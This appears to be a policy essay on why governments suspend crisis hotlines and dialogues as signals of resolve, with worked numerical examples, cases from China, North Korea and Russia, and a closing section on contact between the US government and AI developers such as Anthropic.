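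Some critics of US–China crisis channels think the channels have little value. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, prefers open lines to closed ones but warns against overstating their significance, because it thinks China's political system makes them meaningless. If so, American officials shouldn't be very alarmed when Beijing closes one, or see the closure as proof of great resolve.

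A silent suspension is an especially poor signal, because the rival may not recognize it. According to War on the Rocks, the American experience with Moscow may have led US officials to expect quick answers on any hotline, while Beijing evidently sees hotline messages as less urgent. If a government often takes days to reply, another delay of that length signals little. The government would have to announce the suspension, and its own public would then hear about it too.

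The figure of 6 also leaves out harm that continues after the suspension ends. If technicians need another month to exchange new keys and test the connection, the figure rises to 8. The suspension may also make later messages less credible. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts two kinds of signalling between states. States that want to reassure each other try to show that their goals are compatible, while states that bargain by coercion exaggerate how far their goals conflict in order to get a better deal. A government that suspends a crisis channel is bargaining by coercion, and this damages its ability to reassure. If B comes to see A as more hostile, B will be less inclined to believe A when A truthfully says that its next runaway agent is an accident.

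### When the dilemma is weaker

A government may have good reasons to close a channel that are unrelated to showing resolve. Suppose B has used the line to pass off attacks as accidents so often that nothing B says on it changes A's decisions any more. Closing the line then doesn't raise the chance of disaster, so it isn't reckless. But because A loses nothing by closing it, B learns little from the closure about the trade rule.

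The same is true if B uses the line mainly to gather intelligence, for instance from A's questions about an intrusion. If A loses 3 a month this way and the line prevents expected losses of only 2, A gains 1 a month by closing it. But A could often do better by continuing to listen for warnings and answer simple questions while no longer sharing technical details. If A does close the line, it should tell B why. Otherwise B may think A is bargaining and wait for a demand.

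Suspension is also more attractive to a government that needs the line less than its rival does. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The Express Tribune that China wants the United States to worry about rising military risks in East Asia and change how its forces operate there. An adviser to Lloyd Austin, President Joe Biden's defense secretary, explained China's silence at tense moments in much the same way, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon*. He said that in the Chinese view, Americans who want to avoid crises could simply leave the western Pacific. These are American interpretations of Chinese motives, but they fit Schelling's account closely.

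Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, told the same newspaper that Beijing considers the danger of a military conflict smaller than Washington does. If, in the example, A puts the monthly chance of an incident at 0.5% and B puts it at 2%, A expects to lose 1.5 over three months and B expects to lose 6. The suspension is an effective way to put pressure on B, whose expected loss is four times A's, but it is a poor signal of A's resolve because A expects to lose much less. If B's estimate is right, A is in as much danger as B without knowing it.

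Domestic politics can make suspension even easier. Voters who are angry with B may want their government to do something, and closing a phone line does them no harm that they can see. If A's leaders gain 5 in popularity by suspending the channel, their net loss over three months is 1, and they will suspend it even if they value the withdrawal at only 4. B then learns that suspension is popular in A. The same public can make the suspension hard to end. A leader who has promised not to talk until B gives in will look weak if he takes a call about a stray AI agent a week later, even when he ought to take it.

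The best way out of the dilemma is to suspend a dialogue and leave the emergency line open. A might cancel the next round of talks on testing AI models, where it had hoped to learn from B's methods. Much as with the cancelled aircraft order, A would lose something of value, and B could see that it had. But if an agent from one country got into a hospital network in the other that night, the duty officers could still speak to each other.

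This also carries risk. In August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Analysts quoted in Ng and Liu's *Higher risk of accidental clash as China suspends US defence dialogue* thought an accidental clash had become more likely. The distinction also matters only if somebody answers the emergency line. South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* reports that direct lines between defence ministers and chiefs of staff still existed, but the Chinese side did not answer them that week. A government that wants to suspend only a dialogue should therefore say so and send a test message on the emergency line the same day.

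### Talks as a concession to be earned

In the example so far, both sides want an open channel as a safety device. Many officials and commentators instead see it as a favour that the other side has to earn, and they see a government's silence as withholding that favour.

Chinese officials have often spoken this way about contact with the United States. Foreign Policy's *Why Xi Is Ghosting Biden* (2023) quotes Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, saying that communication "should not be carried out for the sake of communication". David Santoro, head of the Pacific Forum research institute, reports in Asia Times that Chinese participants in unofficial talks insist that Washington cannot create dangers for China and then ask for China's help in managing them. He also quotes a Chinese observer who thinks that China can't use a military hotline to avoid conflict while the two countries lack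 political trust.

A government may also object to some channels because agreeing to discuss an activity can look like accepting it. James Brown, a professor at Temple University's Japan campus, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that if China agreed to a line for discussing American military transits through the South China Sea, others might think it had accepted the transits.

This objection has some force when the channel exists to make a disputed activity safer, but it is much weaker for AI incidents. Beijing can ask whose agents are in a ministry's network without conceding that they had any right to be there. The two governments could remove most of the remaining doubt by agreeing in writing that using the line does not affect either side's position on anything else.

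A crisis channel is useful mainly to governments that distrust each other, so trust should not be a precondition for having one. Political trust may well be necessary for the wider dialogue about what the two sides intend to build.

Some Americans have reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. A commentary in Asia Times (2023) compared the US government to a "desperate suitor" and argued that nothing good comes from appearing as a supplicant to China. Foreign Affairs' *Why China Won't Talk* (2023) argues more cautiously that Washington could meet some of Beijing's demands in return for better lines of communication, but that this would reward dangerous behaviour. It recommends making clear which military behaviour both sides consider unsafe and waiting for Beijing to change its mind.

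An older worry is that a channel gives the other side leverage even while it stays open. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, argued that military talks help China mainly because Washington holds back from pursuing its own interests for fear of losing the talks. If B drops a policy because A might suspend the channel in response, A has gained something without suspending it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because policies that a government never adopts leave little evidence.

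The American critics are right that if B makes concessions to have a line reopened, A has more reason to close it again. But B can refuse to make concessions and still keep its own end staffed, send test messages and answer any call. None of this requires pleading, and it costs B little more than the duty officers' wages.

A government that treats talks as a favour may also need them sooner than it expects. According to Foreign Affairs, China frequently sought contact with the United States about crisis management in the last six months of Donald Trump's first term. Chinese officials wanted reassurance that Trump would not create a crisis in the Taiwan Strait to help his re-election, according to Asia Times. If Washington had insisted that China earn those talks, Beijing would have had to wait longer for that reassurance.

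### Why a promise to stay on the line is hard to keep

A and B would both do well to promise, before any dispute begins, never to suspend the channel. Suppose a government that withdraws a trade rule always loses exactly what the other gains. A successful suspension then moves 12 from one government to the other, and each also loses 6 from the added danger. Neither knows which of them will have the next grievance. If each is equally likely to be the one that suspends the channel, each loses an average of 6 per suspension, because the gains and losses of 12 cancel out.

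Once B adopts the rule, A can gain 12 while losing 6 by breaking its promise, so it will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the net gain of 6. B knows this in advance and has little reason to rely on the promise if A would suffer only some embarrassment for breaking it. The two governments lack a commitment, which would make breaking the promise against A's interest even in the middle of the dispute.

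B can supply part of this commitment itself. If A thinks there is only a 40% chance that suspension will make B give in, it expects to gain 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, which is less than the 6 it loses by suspending. A expects a net loss whenever that chance is below one half. B could therefore protect the line with a firm policy of never making concessions to reopen it, provided A believed it. But B faces a similar temptation to break its commitment. In the third month of silence, during a worrying incident, withdrawing a small trade rule may seem worthwhile to get the line back.

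B can also make itself less dependent on the channel by improving its own investigations, questioning its own developers sooner and setting up another route through a friendly government. Suppose these steps reduce the extra chance of disaster from 10 percentage points to 2. Each side's expected loss from three months of suspension would then be only 1.2. A would lose less by suspending the channel, but B would have much less reason to give A anything in return for ending the suspension.

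### What could support the promise

The most obvious way to support the line is a treaty clause, which might forbid either party to close it, disable it or leave it unanswered because of a disagreement about any other matter. The clause has to cover silence as well as announced withdrawal, unlike the 1963 memorandum between Washington and Moscow, which left both leaders free not to answer.

No court would force A to obey such a clause, but the clause would turn a suspension from an ordinary diplomatic protest into a breach of a treaty, which might worry other governments that have agreements with A. Suppose the breach raised A's loss from suspending by 4, from 6 to 10. A government that valued the withdrawal at 12 would still suspend. If the breach added 7, it would not. A clause too weak to prevent a suspension therefore makes that suspension more alarming, because B can conclude that A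 was willing to lose 10 rather than 6.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes commitments and costly signals as two of the main ways international institutions might influence states. An exemption clause could work in both ways. A government that signed it would have more to lose by suspending the line later, and a government that planned to use the line as leverage would give something up by signing. B could learn a little from A's willingness to sign, though A might refuse for an innocent reason, such as a general dislike of binding agreements.

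A third party, such as a neutral government, could operate the relay so that neither A nor B could disable the whole connection by unplugging its own equipment. Either could still ignore incoming messages, but the operator would have a record of which messages arrived and who acknowledged them, so A would find it harder to blame a silent suspension on a fault. Schelling notes that two people who don't trust each other may find a third whom both trust, and let him hold the stakes. In principle, each government could deposit 7 with the operator and lose it if it suspended the channel, which would be enough to make it keep the promise in the example.

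Rival governments would probably refuse to leave large deposits with anyone, and they might struggle to agree on an operator. They would encrypt their messages, but the operator would still see when they were talking. An operator that one side could coerce or hack would be worse than having no operator. A neutral state could take on the more modest job of publishing a log of successful tests, without the contents, which would be easier for both governments to accept.

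A government can also protect a line by leaving it to duty officers below the political level. Their standing orders would be to answer, so a minister who wanted silence would have to cancel those orders in writing and take responsibility for what followed. Contact at this level also looks less like a favour to the other side, because a leader who refuses to meet his rival can truthfully describe it as technical work, such as engineers comparing server addresses.

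Schelling describes how people use agents to escape pressure, as when a firm hands its customers' unpaid bills to a collection agency so that it doesn't have to hear their pleas. Similarly, a minister who has put a permanent office in charge of the line can tell his angry supporters that closing it isn't his decision. But the office is only as independent as the government allows. Santoro thinks more communication between operational staff would help the United States and China but wouldn't solve everything, because leaders in Beijing make the decisions. A duty officer who fears for his career will stop answering if he senses that his superiors want him to, even without an order.

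Automatic resumption addresses a different problem, that reopening a line can look like giving in. The agreement could end every suspension after 14 days unless the head of government personally renews it. A could then let its suspension lapse without announcing anything or explaining what it had gained. A would also be less likely to leave the line closed through neglect after the quarrel faded. If A's leader renewed the suspension several times, B would learn more from the renewals than from the first angry announcement, because each renewal would show that A was willing to accept another two weeks of danger.

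The agreement could go further and require the line to reopen at once if either side reported an AI incident that met the trigger, though A could still refuse to discuss anything else. This rule would remove most of the danger of a suspension, and therefore most of A's leverage, so a government that wanted to keep that leverage would resist it. Triolo told VOA that the US–China channel could remain useful during periods of heightened tension. For that, Washington and Beijing would need a rule for what happens to the channel when they quarrel, and they don't seem to have published one.

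## What happened when states suspended channels

China, North Korea and Russia have each cut contact with a rival over a political grievance, in some cases repeatedly. The table also includes cases where they cancelled scheduled talks rather than suspending a crisis channel, because communication over the emergency lines often stopped at the same time.

| Case | What the government cut | Stated reason | What stayed open | What it gained | What went wrong meanwhile | How contact resumed |
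|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, April 2001 | Took no American calls for much of a day after a mid-air collision | None | The embassies | Two expressions of sorrow, while it held an American crew | Slow news of the crew | Officials met the ambassador that evening |
| China, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks; left defence hotlines unanswered that week | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Diplomatic contact; hotline equipment | No visible change in policy on Taiwan | Risky encounters at sea and in the air | Presidents' agreement, November 2023 |
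| China, February 2023 | Refused a call between defence chiefs | The US had shot down its balloon | Diplomatic contact | Nothing visible | More risky encounters | The same agreement |
| China, July 2024 | Arms control talks | US arms sales to Taiwan | Military channels | Nothing visible | No known incident | No further round under President Biden |
| North Korea, February 2016 | Its lines to the South | Closure of a joint industrial park | Air traffic line | Nothing; the park stayed shut | Messages by megaphone | Talks in January 2018 |
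| North Korea, June 2020 | Its official lines to the South | Leaflets from the South | UN Command and air traffic lines, probably an intelligence line | A ban on leaflets, promised before the cut | Killing of a South Korean official | Leaders' letters, July 2021 |
| North Korea, August 2021 | The same lines | US–South Korean exercises | UN Command line | Nothing visible; the exercises went ahead | No known incident | North Korea answered again in October |
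| North Korea, since April 2023 | The same lines | None at first | UN Command line | Nothing visible | Mine blast, border crossings, warning shots | Not yet |
| Russia, April 2017 | Syria air-safety arrangement | US missile strike on a Syrian airfield | Other military contact | Nothing visible | No known incident | Military chiefs restored it in May |
| Russia, June 2017 | The same arrangement | US downing of a Syrian jet | The line itself, by the American account | A pause in Australian air strikes | The US shot down a drone | Calls continued within days |
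| Russia, February 2023 | New START inspections and data | US support for Ukraine | Missile launch notices | Nothing visible | Each side knew less about the other's weapons | Never; the treaty expired |

### China and the United States

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that the foreign ministry was not taking his embassy's calls. Officials did not meet him until 7 p.m., almost 12 hours after the collision.

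This may not have been a suspension. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), the American diplomat Darryl Johnson gives several innocent explanations: it was a Sunday, most senior leaders were out of town planting trees, and the government apparently had no 24-hour operations centre. A participant quoted in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* thought Chinese officials needed time to decide how to solve the problem. While they waited, the Americans couldn't know which explanation was right.

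A staffed line would have helped that Sunday, but it probably wouldn't have shortened the crisis much. According to Darryl Johnson, the foreign ministry promised a visit to the crew, but the military at Hainan then delayed it. Talks almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, because he had not let anyone else handle the matter.

China released the 24 crew members after 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. China had wanted an apology, and Prueher (2001) wrote in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* that the Americans were "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's family's loss and for landing without clearance. Both governments could present the outcome to their publics as a success. But holding 24 Americans gave China far more leverage than leaving a few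 calls unanswered.

In August 2022 China suspended some contact with the United States over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It cancelled a talk between regional military commanders, policy talks between the defence ministries, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal migrants, legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these eight measures and does not mention a hotline. Press reports often describe the episode as the suspension of a hotline, as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* does.

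A translation may have added to the confusion. *ITOW* (2022), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, translates the first measure as the cancellation of a "phone call" between commanders, which readers could easily mistake for the disconnection of a line. The press reports were closer to what happened in practice, since Chinese officers left the existing defence hotlines unanswered that week. China had therefore suspended its hotlines as well as its dialogues, but had announced only the suspension of the dialogues.

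Beijing thought it had good reason to cancel exchanges with the United States. It regards Taiwan as part of China and saw a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then second in line to the American presidency, as a breach of Washington's promise to keep its ties with the island unofficial. Xi Jinping had warned President Joe Biden about Taiwan by phone a few days earlier, and Pelosi went anyway, so from Beijing's point of view, talking had just failed. The foreign ministry called its response justified and not excessive (Wang, 2022, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*).

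The measures didn't stop the visits, and another group of American legislators landed in Taiwan on 14 August. The next speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei in April 2023, but China's large military exercises after Pelosi's trip probably had more to do with that than the cancelled meetings did.

The two defence chiefs met again in November 2022, but relations soon worsened. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the American action was irresponsible and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

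China said the balloon was a civilian craft that had accidentally blown off course, and it expressed regret before the Americans shot it down. The United States considered it a spy balloon. Chinese officials may have seen little point in taking a call from a government that had just dismissed their account, but by refusing it they gave up a chance to ask what American forces would do if another balloon appeared. Diplomats kept talking, and the two countries' foreign policy chiefs met in Munich two weeks later.

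In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This made it a dangerous time to have few military contacts. The suspension can't have caused all of the increase, because the count starts in autumn 2021, almost a year before Beijing cancelled the talks. The count is also American, and China considers the flights themselves the provocation.

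Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the three kinds of military contact that China had cancelled. The clearest concession the US made in return at the time was to take a Chinese police forensic institute off a trade blacklist, which the Commerce Department did the day after the summit. Beijing had called the listing an obstacle to cooperation against fentanyl, which it had suspended in 2022. China got no comparable concession on Taiwan, the subject of its original complaint.

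Military contact remained limited after the agreement. UA.News reports that the commander of China's Eastern Theater met the American commander for the Pacific in August 2026, the first such in-person meeting in two years.

China chose a narrower suspension in July 2024, when it put off a second round of arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which its foreign ministry said had damaged the political atmosphere for the talks. The military channels stayed open. That September an American and a Chinese regional commander spoke by video, and China gave the United States some advance notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. This was close to the safer course of suspending a dialogue while keeping the emergency lines open. The suspension had little visible effect on the United States, which kept selling arms to Taiwan.

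### The two Koreas

North Korea has suspended its lines with South Korea so often that its record is the best available test of whether suspension becomes a weaker signal with repetition. Boo and Moon (2021), in *Hotlines between Two Koreas*, count seven shutdowns between 1971, when the first line opened, and 2020. The reasons included the failure of talks in 1980 and South Korea's support for a UN resolution on human rights in 2008. The South usually notices a shutdown quickly, because officers from the two countries normally call each other twice a day to check the lines.

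In February 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test, South Korea closed the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a site in the North where South Korean companies employed North Korean workers. North Korea cut its lines to the South in response. It had already stopped using its line to the UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the 1953 armistice. For several years, the Command's officers sometimes had to read messages across the border through a megaphone. The two Koreas restored their lines in 2018 as relations improved, but Kaesong stayed closed.

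North Korea's suspension of its lines to the South in June 2020 comes closest to a success. North Korea had a real grievance, because activists in the South were sending leaflets against its government over the border, which the two leaders had agreed in 2018 to stop. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, threatened retaliation on 4 June, and within hours South Korea's unification ministry said it was preparing a law against the leaflets. North Korea cut the lines on 9 June and blew up the joint liaison office a week later. South Korea's parliament passed the law in December.

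Seoul had promised the main concession before North Korea carried out its threat. Cutting the channels, or more likely the explosion, may still have helped push the ban through parliament. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2023.

In September 2020, while the line was cut, a South Korean fisheries official disappeared from his ship and drifted into northern waters, where North Korean sailors shot him. Boo and Moon write that a working military line could have prevented his death. That's possible, since the South could have asked for his return, but the North often ignored the line even when it was open. Asia Business Daily's *Inter-Korean Military Communications Cut Off Again After 2 Years* reports that the North had not answered protests about artillery fire in November 2019 and a shooting at a guard post in May 2020.

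North Korea could still communicate when it wanted to, and sent an apology from Kim Jong Un three days after the killing. According to Michigan Public (2021), the line between the two intelligence agencies stayed open after the cut. Boo and Moon suspect this too, though they also write that the two Koreas had no lines left.

That intelligence line had proved useful in 2002, after a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean one and killed six sailors. Boo and Moon write that the North quickly sent word that local commanders were solely responsible and that it regretted the clash. They credit the message with helping to prevent escalation. Their source is the memoir of Lim Dong-won, a former intelligence chief who had helped set up the line, so he may have overrated it.

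North and South Korea restored their official lines on 27 July 2021, after their leaders had exchanged letters for several months. Both governments called it a step towards rebuilding trust (TRT World, *Koreas restore cross border communications, seek improved ties*). About two weeks later, the North stopped answering again because of military exercises by South Korea and the United States. It started answering again in October, three days after announcing a missile test (TRT World, *Two Koreas restore hotline despite North's missile tests*).

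On 7 April 2023 North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls without explanation. Four days later a South Korean spokesman could say only that his ministry was "weighing the possibility of a unilateral cut-off", the South China Morning Post reported. South Korean officials had decades of practice in interpreting these silences, but they could not immediately tell whether the cause was political or technical.

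Repeatedly cutting the lines can weaken the signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose serious and minor grievances are equally common, and the North cuts the lines over 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the minor ones. Seoul can then be 90% sure that a cut means a serious grievance. If the North starts cutting the lines over 60% of the minor ones, Seoul can be only 60% sure.

The events fit this only loosely. In 2020 Seoul offered a law, and its president wrote letters for months to get the lines back. In 2021 the exercises went ahead, and after April 2023 Seoul made no comparable concession. However, a more conservative president had taken office in 2022, which may explain the change just as well. The North's aims also changed at the end of 2023, when Kim Jong Un declared the South a hostile state and gave up on reunification. If the North no longer wants anything from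 the South, it isn't staying silent to bargain. This case is now closer to a permanent break than to a suspension.

Repeated cuts can also make people doubt that the line will work in an emergency, and it's hard to plan around a line that the other side may disconnect over leaflets. Boo and Moon think North Korea's repeated cuts have severely undermined the credibility of the lines.

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, who favours conciliation, said in June 2026 that all channels with North Korea were cut and that small clashes still occurred (Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026)). On 21 September, a mine in the demilitarized zone between the two countries injured three South Korean soldiers. The Korea Times' *Land mine explodes in DMZ during military operation* (2026) reports more than 20 border crossings in a month, compared with 17 in all of 2025.

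A joint inquiry by the UN Command and the South Korean military concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted mines south of the border. The North denied this and called the incident a "self-staged farce" (Bahk, 2026, *Military demands NK apology over DMZ mine blast*). If the inquiry is right, a phone line might not have prevented the injuries. It would be more useful for addressing the underlying disagreement about exactly where the border runs. South Korea has twice proposed military talks to settle this, and in October it had to renew the offer in a public statement addressed to Pyongyang (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*).

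Public statements are a poor substitute for a private line between the two Koreas because neither government can easily retreat from what it has told its own public. When South Korean troops fired warning shots in October, Kim Yo Jong replied through state media that border guards would show "no mercy" if such shots caused harm (Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to build communication channels to prevent border clashes* (2026)). Still, the two have so far avoided a larger clash. When the North accused the South of flying drones over its territory in January 2026, Lee's government quickly opened an investigation and promised to prevent a repetition (Bosack's *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea* (2026)).

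North Korea has been more careful with the Americans. In October 2024 it announced that it had telephoned US forces about its construction work at the border, to prevent "misjudgement and accidental conflict". It refused to talk to Seoul but kept a line to the UN Command, whose largest member, the United States, could do it the most harm. That line is probably one reason the silence between the Koreas hasn't led to anything worse.

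### Russia and the United States

From September 2015, Russian and American aircraft were both carrying out air strikes in Syria. To avoid collisions, the two militaries signed a memorandum under which they exchanged information about their flights (Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia suspends air safety deal with US*). They called this *deconfliction*, which means keeping forces out of each other's way.

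In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield after a chemical attack that it blamed on the Syrian government. It had first used the line to warn Russian troops at the base. Russia rejected the accusation, condemned the strike as aggression against its ally, and suspended the memorandum from 8 April. The two countries' military chiefs agreed to restore it a month later.

On 18 June an American fighter shot down a Syrian jet that was bombing American-backed forces. Russia's defence ministry complained that the Americans had not used the line to warn it, ended cooperation under the memorandum and demanded an investigation (Daily Maverick's *Russia to track coalition planes in Syria, halts US hotline* (2017)). The Americans said they had phoned the Russians earlier that day to ask for a halt to fighting on the ground. Both accounts may be true, because a call about the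 ground fighting would not have warned Russia that the Americans were about to shoot down a jet.

The two sides apparently never stopped using the line for long. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said on the day of Russia's announcement that they had used it within the previous few hours. RFE/RL's *Pentagon Says Russia Still Using Crisis Hotline To Avoid Clashes In Syria* reports that an American spokesman described it on 23 June as "open and in use". Russia may have wanted to show anger without endangering its pilots. If so, it chose sensibly, but a government gives up very little when it announces a suspension that hardly interrupts the calls, so the other side learns little about its resolve.

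Russia's suspension coincided with its opponents changing their behaviour. The United States moved some of its aircraft in Syria (DW), and Australia temporarily halted its strikes there. But Russia had also announced that it would treat coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets, which would worry any pilot even if the channel were open. Despite the pressure, the Americans shot down an armed drone flown by Syria's allies two days after the jet (NPR's *Australia halts airstrikes in Syria after Russian military threat* (2017)).

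Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes another way Russia sought leverage. President Vladimir Putin held out the prospect of closer military cooperation in Syria, which some Americans wanted. He could use this to bargain while both sides continued the basic safety calls.

In February 2023 Putin suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. He argued that Russia could not let American inspectors into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russian officials also feared that inspections could help Ukraine attack the bases, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The fear had some basis, since Ukrainian drones had hit a Russian bomber base the previous December. The Arms Control Association objected in *Putin's Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* that the treaty did not allow such a suspension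 and that the decision harmed Russia's own security.

Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits and would still notify the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. But on 29 March Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that "all forms of notifications" had stopped, including test launch warnings (Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*). The next day he said that notices under the 1988 agreement would continue (ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023)). If Russia had launched a test missile without warning between the two statements, American officers would have had no settled rule for interpreting it.

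The remaining notices proved useful in November 2024, when Russia warned Washington through the nuclear risk reduction centres about 30 minutes before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had no formal duty to give the warning because the missile was not intercontinental. American officers watching the launch already had reason to think it was not the start of a nuclear attack, although the warning could have been deceptive.

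Ryabkov had said that the suspension would last until Washington gave up its "hostile policy", chiefly over Ukraine (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023)). Washington instead kept arming Ukraine, and in June 2023 it stopped telling Russia where US missiles and launchers were. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the suspension still in force.

In March 2022, about a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a separate line between the American command in Europe and the Russian defence ministry. Relations were at least as bad as during any suspension in the table, but both sides had aircraft near Ukraine's borders and feared an accident. That November, American officials said they had used the line for only one substantive call, about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Regular tests also showed each side that the other would answer,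 so the line could be useful even when it was rarely used.

A year later, on 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Austin and his Russian counterpart spoke by phone the next day. Five weeks earlier, China's defence minister had refused Austin's call about the balloon, although China and the United States were not on opposite sides of a war. Bad relations alone therefore don't explain why a government refuses to talk. Russia and the United States had decades of experience with military emergencies and expected more of them over Ukraine, whereas China was more inclined to treat a call as a favour.

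### What the cases can show about concessions and accidents

The suspending government got something close to what it wanted from the other side in only two of the 11 cases. China got expressions of sorrow in 2001 while it held an American crew, and North Korea got a leaflet law that Seoul had promised before the North suspended the lines. The blacklist decision of 2023 was a concession in return for resumed cooperation on drugs, but it didn't concern Taiwan. In most of the other cases, the policy that the suspending government objected to continued.

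This is fairly weak evidence against suspension as a tool of pressure, because a threat that works never becomes a suspension and so wouldn't appear in the table. If an American official quietly dropped a plan because he expected China to stop answering the phone, the public would probably never hear of it. Governments may also suspend contact for reasons other than winning concessions. Beijing had to respond to Pelosi's visit somehow, and cancelling meetings was less dangerous than its missile launches around Taiwan. Russia kept foreign inspectors away from bases that Ukraine was attacking, which may have been all it expected to achieve.

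The accidents are also hard to attribute to the suspensions. The strongest case is the death of the South Korean official in 2020, but the North might have ignored a call even if the line had been open. Chinese intercepts became more frequent before Beijing cancelled the talks, so the cancellation did not start the increase. Governments usually suspend contact when relations are getting worse, and worsening relations produce more clashes whether or not the channels are open.

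None of the 11 suspensions led to a war, but there are too few cases to tell whether suspending a channel is nearly harmless or very dangerous. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of starting a war, an unacceptable risk to take over a speaker's travel plans, the chance of getting through all 11 without one would still have been about 31%.

Governments also chose to leave some channels open. North Korea kept its line to the UN Command in 2020, Russia kept sending launch notices in 2023, and China kept its military channels open in 2024. Most of the recorded suspensions were therefore partial, and it would be rash to infer from them that two nuclear powers could safely cut every channel.

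Secrecy could distort the evidence in either direction. Armed forces have good reason to hide a near miss, especially one that a phone call would have prevented. They may also have stayed in touch through intelligence officers or a third country while their governments claimed not to be talking. The public knows mainly from American officers that the calls about Syria continued.

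## When a government and an AI developer stop talking

When Russia announced in 2017 that it was ending cooperation with the United States over Syria, Russian officers kept talking to the Americans because Russian pilots were in danger. A government that quarrels with an AI developer may have less to fear from ending contact, because the people a warning would have protected often work for neither of them.

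Contact can break down in three ways. The government may cut off a company it wants to punish. The company may send only the reports the law requires. Or the law that protects their exchanges may lapse. A lapse isn't strictly a suspension, because nobody has decided to stop answering, but warnings may still stop.

Suppose a developer finds that its AI agents have been exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals use. If officials refuse its calls, they can't ask the people who can best explain what the agents did, and hospitals that rely on official warnings stay exposed. If the developer now reports only what the law requires, the hospitals may hear nothing until someone has been badly hurt. If the law has lapsed, a large hospital group with its own contacts may still hear about the flaw, but a small hospital that depends on government bulletins won't.

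Officials can't easily detect when a developer cuts its communication to the legal minimum. If its reports fall from 12 a year to 4, the developer may have become safer or may just be disclosing less. No leading developer seems to have announced such a cut, but a company that had made one would have little reason to say so.

### The defence department and Anthropic

The dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic began over a contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop both. If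 it refused, he would either declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

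Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies had blocked Claude or ordered its removal. None of the orders the judge quotes required anyone to refuse a warning from the company. The public record therefore shows that the agencies stopped doing business with the company, but it doesn't clearly show that they suspended a crisis channel.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, came closest to cutting safety work. It told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The agency had been helping Anthropic test whether its models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. They had also built a filter that recognized worrying conversations about nuclear technology with 96% accuracy in early trials. It is unclear whether the stop-work orders covered any of this joint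 work. The filter was already running on Claude, so a pause would have delayed new tests and improvements but left it in place.

Some talks continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Undersecretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to an agreement. Two days earlier, Michael had called the company "hostile" in the memo justifying the designation.

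The government also had more reason to stay in touch than it may have known. Anthropic began using an early version of its Mythos model internally on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. In the company's tests, Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it released the model outside the company. If those officials had taken the president's order as a ban on all contact, they might have learned about Mythos from press reports.

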